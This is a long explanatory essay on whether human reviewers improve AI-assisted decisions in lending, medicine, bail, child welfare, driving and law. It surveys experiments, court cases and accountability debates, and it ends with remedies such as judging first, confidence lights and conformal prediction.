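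When participants received both the AI's explanations and the right answers, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. When participants received explanations without the right answers, people and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). A plausible reason is that an explanation sounds equally convincing whether or not the AI is right, until people can check it against the outcome. But no study in the set experimentally varied whether participants received the right answers, and the studies that provided them may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary this feedback.

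If they are right, the pessimistic average may underestimate what trained reviewers can do. This is less clear for loan reviewers, because their feedback is limited, as it was in the experiments. A reviewer can learn that a loan she approved went bad, but not that an applicant she refused would have repaid, so the feedback could gradually teach her to refuse more people.

### Doctors and systems that outperform them

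In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors concluded from such research in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who stay in the loop to correct its errors will probably make care worse (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. The American Medical Association disagreed, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

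Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the 2024 meta-analysis and on tests in which AI outperformed doctors, though they acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. Medical Economics discloses that two of the co-authors have a commercial interest. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

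Their premise about AI's performance looks stronger than it did a few years ago, but their conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a system can be far better than doctors and still be wrong often enough for a selective reviewer to help. If it misses one diagnosis in six, a doctor who intervenes only when she has solid evidence against its answer could prevent some of those errors, even if she would solve far fewer cases than the system on her own. The risk is that she also intervenes when she lacks such evidence.

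Recent trials suggest that doctors using AI perform much better than doctors alone, but little or no better than the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians using conventional resources had an average diagnostic score of 75%. With a chatbot designed for collaboration, they scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not statistically different from the collaborative results. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* found much the same, though it tested only five cases: physicians scored 29.0 points alone and 33.6 with AI, and the AI alone scored 33.8.

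Results seem more favourable in Strong, Rogers and colleagues' review of 140 healthcare studies, most of which reported benefits for human-AI teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A team can also perform better than a doctor alone but worse than the software alone.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that what matters in practice is whether physicians perform better with AI than without it, because the AI's role is to support them. That comparison makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool for its doctors. But it can't justify a rule that requires a doctor's review, because the alternative to such a rule is using the AI without the doctor.

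Doctors know things that AI systems miss. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from analytica-world, describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians. But when the AI failed, people often knew the right answer, and groups that combined people and AI were the most accurate. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports a test in which senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% of the time when a formula gave equal weight to their confidence and the AI's probability.

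In these studies, a calculation combined people's own judgments with the AI's, and nobody overrode the AI. The doctors' knowledge improved the result, but no individual doctor could overturn a right answer, so their success isn't evidence that ordinary review, in which a reviewer can override the AI, improves decisions.

### Too little trust and too much

Reviewers overturn right answers partly because they distrust algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented in 2015 that people tend to discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than the available human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In the formula, aversion raises f, but it also raises h, because a reviewer who overrides more often will catch more errors, even if only by chance.

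Radiologists seem to show something similar. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them by one common measure of accuracy. Yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and it lowered accuracy when the AI's confidence was low.

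Other experiments have found the reverse. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported widespread reliance on algorithmic advice, which they noted fits badly with the popular idea that people distrust algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes this tendency as the opposite of aversion, with lay people giving more weight to an algorithm's advice than to equivalent advice from a human.

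A reviewer can trust the system too much and still make its output worse. In an experiment described in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could use estimates from a statistical model or from people, which the researchers had matched to be almost identical. The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept an estimate unchanged, and even more often when they could adjust the estimate.

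The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and made smaller adjustments when they did. The students weren't experts and had only short profiles to go on, so an experienced loan officer might do better. Still, a lender that employs reviewers to catch serious errors is relying on them to correct large errors more readily than small ones, which these students failed to do.

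### Fair and unfair recommendations

A reviewer could make decisions fairer without changing the number of errors, for example by rejecting recommendations that favour men. The European Commission tested this on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated.

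According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced bias against women but not bias over nationality, so changing the AI helped women more than professional oversight did. In interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

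It isn't surprising that the professionals failed to distinguish the two systems, because a single recommendation to refuse a woman looks the same whether or not the system refuses women too often. Even a professional who suspected bias would have to guess which refusals it had caused.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), an American experiment on résumé screening, found similar results. Its 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI that favoured particular racial groups. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Their choices were biased only when the system was, so their presence added human approval to the discrimination without reducing it. The participants had no job or reputation at stake,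 but the professionals in the Commission's experiment, who knew their field, did no better.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges, by contrast, often override algorithms. In many American courts, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial, and the judge decides what to do. Researchers can't easily tell whether the judge or the algorithm is right, because they can see what released defendants do but not what jailed defendants would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, and lenders have it too with the people they refuse.

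*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, a score, produced a recommendation in every case, either to release the defendant without payment or to demand cash bail, but the judge saw it only in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge did not see it. Seeing it reduced this to about 25% but did not change the judge's error rate.

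The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have offended if released. These results would disappoint anyone who bought the algorithm to improve the judge's decisions, but they are a good argument for having a judge review its recommendations.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a very different result in another American city. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They could do this because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when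 they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The remaining tenth of judges did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone unconnected to the case had been arrested for a serious violent crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, treats these explanations as suggestive because the sample included 62 judges.

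The studies may conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant, so they credit a judge only for choosing the right people to release, not for being more lenient than the algorithm. In Dane County, much of the judge's advantage came from demanding cash bail less often. Similarly, a loan reviewer might keep approving people just below the cut-off because it is too strict. Her corrections are right, but the manager could make them for every applicant by lowering the cut-off.

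Overrides can also be unfair. *Man and machine* reports that judges in Virginia who departed from the algorithm's advice gave Black defendants longer sentences. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges could point to the recommendation if a release went wrong. But judges there overrode predictions of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so some people the algorithm would have helped didn't benefit.

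Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding about hiring. In a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, managers who often overrode the results of a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Like most of the judges, these managers had met the people they were assessing, and their overrides still made the decisions worse.

### Allegheny County: when the score was wrong

The most encouraging evidence comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, workers have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children, based on public records on welfare, criminal justice and health. For the highest scores, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

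Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault sometimes made database queries return zeros instead of the real figures, so workers had seen some scores that were too high or too low. This gave researchers a rare chance to study how experienced people used a real system that had made known errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded to the wrong ones.

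The workers paid attention to the tool, since their decisions moved closer to its assessments after the launch. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, and they overrode most of the wrong recommendations. They didn't overlook children whose scores were too low. They had a slight tendency to follow wrong scores when closing the report required a supervisor's approval.

They could do this because the score was only part of what they knew. A worker had heard what the caller said about the child and could look at the family's records herself. A false zero in the calculation didn't change the caller's account of a child with bruises, so she could notice that the score conflicted with that account without understanding the software.

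Racial and socioeconomic disparities were also substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports the same for race. The tool itself didn't narrow the gaps that existed before its launch, although reducing racial bias was one of the county's reasons for adopting it. Cheng and Stapleton (2022), whose research GroupLens describes, note that results elsewhere are mixed and that people and algorithms together made discrimination worse in some pretrial courts.

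The evidence from Allegheny County is limited. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. Fogliato and colleagues could compare the workers' decisions with corrected scores, but a corrected score is still a prediction and doesn't show whether a particular child was in danger. Smaller disparities also don't prove that the county investigated the right families. But even Green, who concludes that people usually override algorithms for the worse, acknowledges that the hotline's staff overrode many errors.

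There is little reason to expect a reviewer to improve on a good system unless she has information that it lacks. That information has to be relevant, and she has to know how much weight to give it. The judges who did worse than their algorithm had plenty of extra information. If the lender's employee sees only the score and the figures behind it, she is judging the same evidence as the system, probably less accurately. She would have relevant new information if she telephoned the applicant and learned that the applicant had never lived at the address on the credit record.

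## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose the reviewer doesn't telephone, and the lender refuses the applicant because of another woman's debts. Most people would say somebody should be accountable, but "accountable" can mean four things. Someone may have to explain the decision, by saying which debts counted and where the figures came from. Someone may be blameworthy, because they could and should have acted differently. Someone may be legally liable, and a court can punish them or make them pay damages. And someone may have to put things right, by correcting the record, reopening the application and fixing whatever mixed up the two women.

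The party that can explain a wrong decision, the one liable for it, the one who deserves blame and the one who can correct it may all be different. If a credit bureau mixes up its records, perhaps only an engineer there can explain the error. A company can be liable for an employee's mistake even if its directors did nothing wrong. The reviewer may deserve blame for not opening the file, but she can't correct the bureau's records because she has no access to them. Codes that make the reviewer "responsible" for the result often don't specify which of these four roles the word refers to.

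### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in the use of machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that a learning machine may behave in ways neither could have predicted, so blaming them would be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame itself. For example, the lender's system might learn from past loans that people who apply after midnight rarely repay, and therefore refuse a night nurse, even though neither the developer nor the manager chose that rule or knew it existed.

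A named reviewer closes the gap only if she has the knowledge and control that the others lacked. She may have seen the recommendation and signed it, but if her screen shows only a score, she knows even less about the midnight rule than the developer does.

The gap is also narrower than it first appears, because it concerns only blame. The law can make a company pay for harm that nobody foresaw, as it does with many defective products, and the lender can reconsider the nurse's application without blaming anyone. Even if nobody could have predicted this refusal, whoever chose to let a system with unpredictable rules assess loans can be blamed for that choice if it was careless.

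A reviewer may contribute very little to the decisions she signs. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies a model called ResQu, which measures how much of an outcome is due to the human. In one control-room scenario, the automated alert was so much better than the operator at recognising faults that a rational operator would always obey it. Her causal responsibility was therefore zero, although the law might still hold her fully responsible. A loan reviewer whose system is wrong in 1% of files is in a similar position, because she does best by almost never objecting.

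However, an operator who scores zero can still be at fault. If she obeys the alert without checking her instruments, she has neglected her job, even though she contributes as little as a operator who checks them first and then obeys.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

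One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

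But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Nothing in the room showed that workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had kept the plant running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public paid much less attention to the people who had chosen the instruments and neglected the maintenance. The loan reviewer is in a similar position, approving the merging of two credit records on a screen that doesn't show the dates of birth.

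The nearest human doesn't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine led to massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault, and that the technicians couldn't have seen the machine malfunction. She expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. A wrongful loan refusal rarely makes the news, so the reviewer probably has less to fear from journalists than from a manager looking for someone to discipline.

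Elish writes about how Americans perceive blame, and leaves legal liability aside. A fatal crash in Arizona tested both.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was a human on the loop, meaning she was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

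The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal fault. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each change it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer prevent.

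Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It found that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her personal phone. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

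Investigators also found much to criticise at Uber. The company had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had begun sending out test cars with one operator instead of two. Cameras recorded its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, which could have revealed phone use. The software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers occasionally encountered them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

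The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to counter their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing causes. The board noted that research consistently finds people "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

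Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019, county attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She didn't explain why in her letter. Polk had taken over the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. The local office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

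*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls Vasquez a moral crumple zone, and applies the term whether or not the operator could have helped prevent the failure. Used so broadly, the term no longer distinguishes a scapegoat from someone who neglected her job. Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg's life, but Uber's decisions made a distracted driver more likely and more dangerous. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It could presumably have done these things earlier, so Vasquez deserved only part of the blame.

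### How people divide the blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports experiments in which people judged crashes involving a human and a machine that shared control. In one story, a car's brakes fail as it approaches a man on a mountain road. The driver fails to steer into the empty lane, and the self-driving software fails to override him. In other versions, the software makes the mistake and the human fails to correct it, as a loan reviewer might. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less.

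*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites an analysis of social media comments in which people blamed automated driving systems and the publicity for them, as well as human drivers. But it also cites research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars responsible even though the occupants had no direct control over the car, partly because people expected them to foresee the harm. A loan reviewer therefore can't rely on observers to consider how little her screen showed her.

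Reviewers' own sense of responsibility seems more realistic. Douer and Meyer (2021), in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked participants to classify items with help from systems of varying quality. Their ratings of their own responsibility correlated strongly with the predictions of the ResQu model, in which a person contributes less as the system gets better. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have.

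Overseeing an AI for months without seeing any effect can be discouraging. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors were unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers improved the reviewing software, and they had reason to doubt it because their feedback went into the assistant only once. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but a loan reviewer who never learns what became of her overrides may well feel the same, and she may not feel responsible for decisions even if her employer says she is.

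### Does the reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Green doubts whether people can carry out oversight rules. He also argues that the rules let agencies adopt systems they should have repaired or rejected, and then blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

Green gives the example of a Wisconsin case about risk scores in sentencing. The state's Supreme Court was concerned that the COMPAS score might be inaccurate and biased, so it required a list of warnings as well as judicial discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this contradictory, because a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

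Green's other examples involve agencies that defended their own systems. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

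In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for presenting a system as safe by mentioning a human in the loop without saying what that human does. They compare it to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They also point to a legal incentive in the EU's proposed directive on AI liability, which the Commission has withdrawn. The directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have gained by adding a nominal reviewer. They advise asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it.

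There is good evidence that organisations cite human oversight when they defend a system. The Austrian agency did this, Allegheny County cited its supervisors' discretion, and Uber cited its risk team when drivers challenged their deactivation. The Wisconsin ruling is stronger evidence because the court made human discretion a condition of using the score.

It is harder to show that an organisation would have rejected a system without a human to review its output. Green chose his examples to illustrate an argument, and Wilson and colleagues offer a concept but no data on adopters. A researcher could test the claim by searching procurement records for systems that an agency approved only after adding a reviewer, and checking whether the agency measured what the reviewer achieved. Citing the human reviewer is not always misleading, since Allegheny County's hotline workers overrode most of the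 wrong scores.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Personal accountability makes more sense for a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases, because she can look up every case before filing. That gives her the knowledge and control that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the court asked him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he proposed to file. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay about $39,000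 in fees and costs.

Such cases are becoming more common. Damien Charlotin's public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records court cases involving false material generated by AI, mostly invented citations. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026) reported that it had 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

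People without a lawyer, who have no licence to lose, account for 60% of the American cases in an analysis reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). But the number of American decisions involving a lawyer has also risen, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October, by the count in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). The daily rate in 2026 was more than twice that of 2025.

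In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Rodriguez (2026) concludes that courts have punished lawyers inconsistently and failed to deter them. Similar errors have led to anything from a warning to a suspension. Financial penalties have been small on average. Legal Reader reports a recorded total of more than $1.15 million, or roughly $1,000 for each American case documented between January 2025 and June 2026.

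The rising count doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers now write with AI. If that number tripled from 2025 to 2026, the share of briefs with invented citations fell. Better detection may also have raised the count, but eDiscovery Today doubts that it explains much, since people would then have found more of the older cases too. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, thinks a lawyer who has personally paid a sanction is unlikely to skip the checking again. Sanctions may therefore have limited the problem, but they haven't stopped it from growing.

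A court may also expect lawyers to catch each other's errors. The ABA Journal reported that a court in Minneapolis called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which turned out to be invented, though it didn't sanction him for this.

### Doctors can be at fault either way

A doctor usually can't verify an AI diagnosis by looking it up. The endocrinologist with the suspicious thyroid scan could be sued whether she followed the tool or rejected it. If she wrongly rejected it, the written warning she ignored would be in the file.

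In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors would judge such choices. They gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly if she had accepted the advice. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not similarly protect her.

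Disagreeing with the AI, then, was not safer for the doctor in either situation. These opinions came from people who had read a short story, whereas real malpractice cases involve expert witnesses and a long medical record. But if doctors expect jurors to think this way, they have a reason to go along with the software when they should question it.

Doctors may also be sued for faults they did not cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes front-line clinicians as potential "liability sinks", who bear the legal burden because they are often the easiest people to sue. A clinician's failure to intervene is also much more visible than a hospital's decision to buy a tool that raises too many false alarms.

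### A refusal signed in 50 seconds

Suppose the lender's employee spent 50 seconds on the refusal based on another woman's debts. At that pace, she signs 576 files in an eight-hour day. She can't explain the refusal, because she read only the recommendation. The lender has to explain it, and will need the credit bureau's help.

How much blame she deserves depends on why she took 50 seconds. If she had ten minutes for each file and spent most of that time on her phone, her position is much like Vasquez's, and she shares the blame with supervisors who never checked her work. If the lender expected 576 files a day, most of the blame belongs to whoever set that target, though she could still have told someone that she wasn't reading the files. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI, but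 sanctioned only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

The applicant would normally bring any legal claim against the lender, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. Any compensation would depend on the country and on what the refusal cost her. But even if the lender pays, it can dismiss the employee and leave the target unchanged.

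Good records would make that harder to justify. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with groups of drones in emergencies, recommends logs that show what an operator could see when she approved a decision. If the lender's log contains only the employee's name and the time of her click, she appears to have made the decision. If it also shows that her screen displayed no dates of birth and that she had 575 other files to sign that day, it points to the people who designed the screen and set the target.

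The employee can do little to correct the error, because the bureau has to separate the two women's records and the lender has to reassess the application. Someone must also have the power to suspend a faulty system and accept responsibility for it, as FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues. At the lender, that would be a manager or director, who could stop further refusals until engineers had found out how many other applicants had a stranger's debts on their records.

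## What makes human review work, and what could replace it

The employee who refused a loan in 50 seconds could not see that the debts belonged to another woman or correct the credit bureau's record. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person in her position can do this effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

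The reviewer needs causal power, meaning that her actions can change the outcome. An override button doesn't give her this if her manager reverses every override. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it, so her screen has to show the dates of birth. She needs self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the work. Some jobs are so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander, and trying harder won't help for long. She also needs fitting intentions. A racist who overrides approvals for Black applicants certainly lacks them, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on how many files she completes may lack them too.

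According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the requirements for moral responsibility. We don't usually blame people for something they couldn't affect, couldn't have known about or couldn't help doing. The fourth condition is necessary because the racist reviewer has power, knowledge and self-control, and so is fully responsible for her decisions, but is useless as a safeguard.

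If this is right, a lender that blames the reviewer for missing the mixed-up records has to maintain that she had the power, knowledge and self-control to catch the mistake. If she lacked any of them, she was never an effective safeguard, and the lender shouldn't have presented her as one. The argument is about moral responsibility, and a court might still hold her or her employer liable.

The conditions are better for explaining why oversight failed than for confirming that it works. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions system. Ana, the cautious loan reviewer, might appear to meet all four conditions and still add more errors than she removes when the system is wrong in only 5% of files. Arguably she doesn't know enough, but the lender would discover this only by measuring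 her decisions.

### Training, warnings and explanations

Even after 20 hours of training, the most obvious remedy, the 44 physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. A warning takes less effort than training. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had 93 people choose job applicants using an AI dashboard that made mistakes. They told one group that the system could make errors, told another that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a third only general information.

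The people who heard about errors checked more, opening an average of 15 detailed pages in the first of two tasks, compared with 8 in the group with general information. But they didn't choose better applicants. Out of five suitable candidates, they picked an average of 4.4 in both tasks, while the comparison group picked 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Worryingly, they still rated their own decisions more highly than the comparison group did.

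The result may be too pessimistic, since the comparison group already chose so well that it had little room to improve. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better, but careful people may simply do both. The reminder about responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not make them check significantly more. A code that declares the reviewer responsible for the result may therefore change who is held accountable for mistakes without preventing them.

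Explanations have a similar weakness. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of how the algorithm worked helped more of them identify the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. People can recognise bad advice without knowing what to do instead. A loan reviewer might learn that the system penalises people who have moved house often, and still not know how much to raise the score of an applicant who has moved three times.

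Feedback on past decisions worked better in the same experiment, improving participants' decisions and their ability to identify the bias. Walter thinks feedback is most promising where the algorithm, the task, the data and the people stay the same. However, loan reviewers get little feedback on their decisions.

### Judging first, and a traffic light

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. Sterz and colleagues think it can partly counter reviewers' tendency to stick with the first answer they see, though people like the system less when they have to work this way. Its results in medicine are disappointing. It didn't improve overall accuracy in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker's group, whose participants gave up right answers when the AI disagreed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues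 found that clinicians did about as well whether they diagnosed first or saw the AI's opinion first.

A lender could still find the procedure useful. If the reviewer writes "approve", sees the system's "refuse" and changes her answer, the record shows that she had the right answer and deferred to the system. If she writes "refuse" from the start, she probably missed the error herself. These two problems need different remedies, and an ordinary log of final decisions can't show which one occurred.

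Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to direct doctors' attention instead. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Everyone evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

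Assessors graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The physicians with the extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial is among the best evidence that a small change to the screen can help, but it can't show whether the benchmark figure or the light was responsible.

It also tested the light under favourable conditions. The researchers inserted the errors into one model's advice, so the three other models had a good chance of noticing them. When models share a mistake, perhaps because they learned it from the same textbooks, the light will be green and the doctor will have even more reason to trust the wrong advice. If the light is usually right, people could also start to follow it without checking, as they do with other machine outputs.

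### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If a doctor can use a rating to see which cases need attention, a hospital could use it to decide which cases reach her at all. One method for this is conformal prediction, in which the system gives a list of possible answers for each case instead of a single one. The lists will contain the right answer at a rate chosen in advance, say 95%.

Suppose the lender has many past loans whose outcomes it knows. For each loan, it looks up the probability the system gave to the outcome that occurred. If this probability was at least 12% for 95 in every 100 loans, 12% becomes the cut-off. For a new applicant, the system lists every outcome to which it gives a probability of at least 12%. When it gives an applicant a 96% chance of repaying and a 4% chance of defaulting, the list contains only "repay", and the software can decide by itself. When the chances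 are 60% and 40%, the list contains both outcomes and the file goes to the reviewer. As long as new applicants resemble the old ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the outcome that later occurs.

Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people decided more accurately on certain tasks when they had to choose from such a list. The list is more useful to a doctor with twenty possible diagnoses, who can concentrate on three, than to a loan reviewer, who learns only that the system is unsure.

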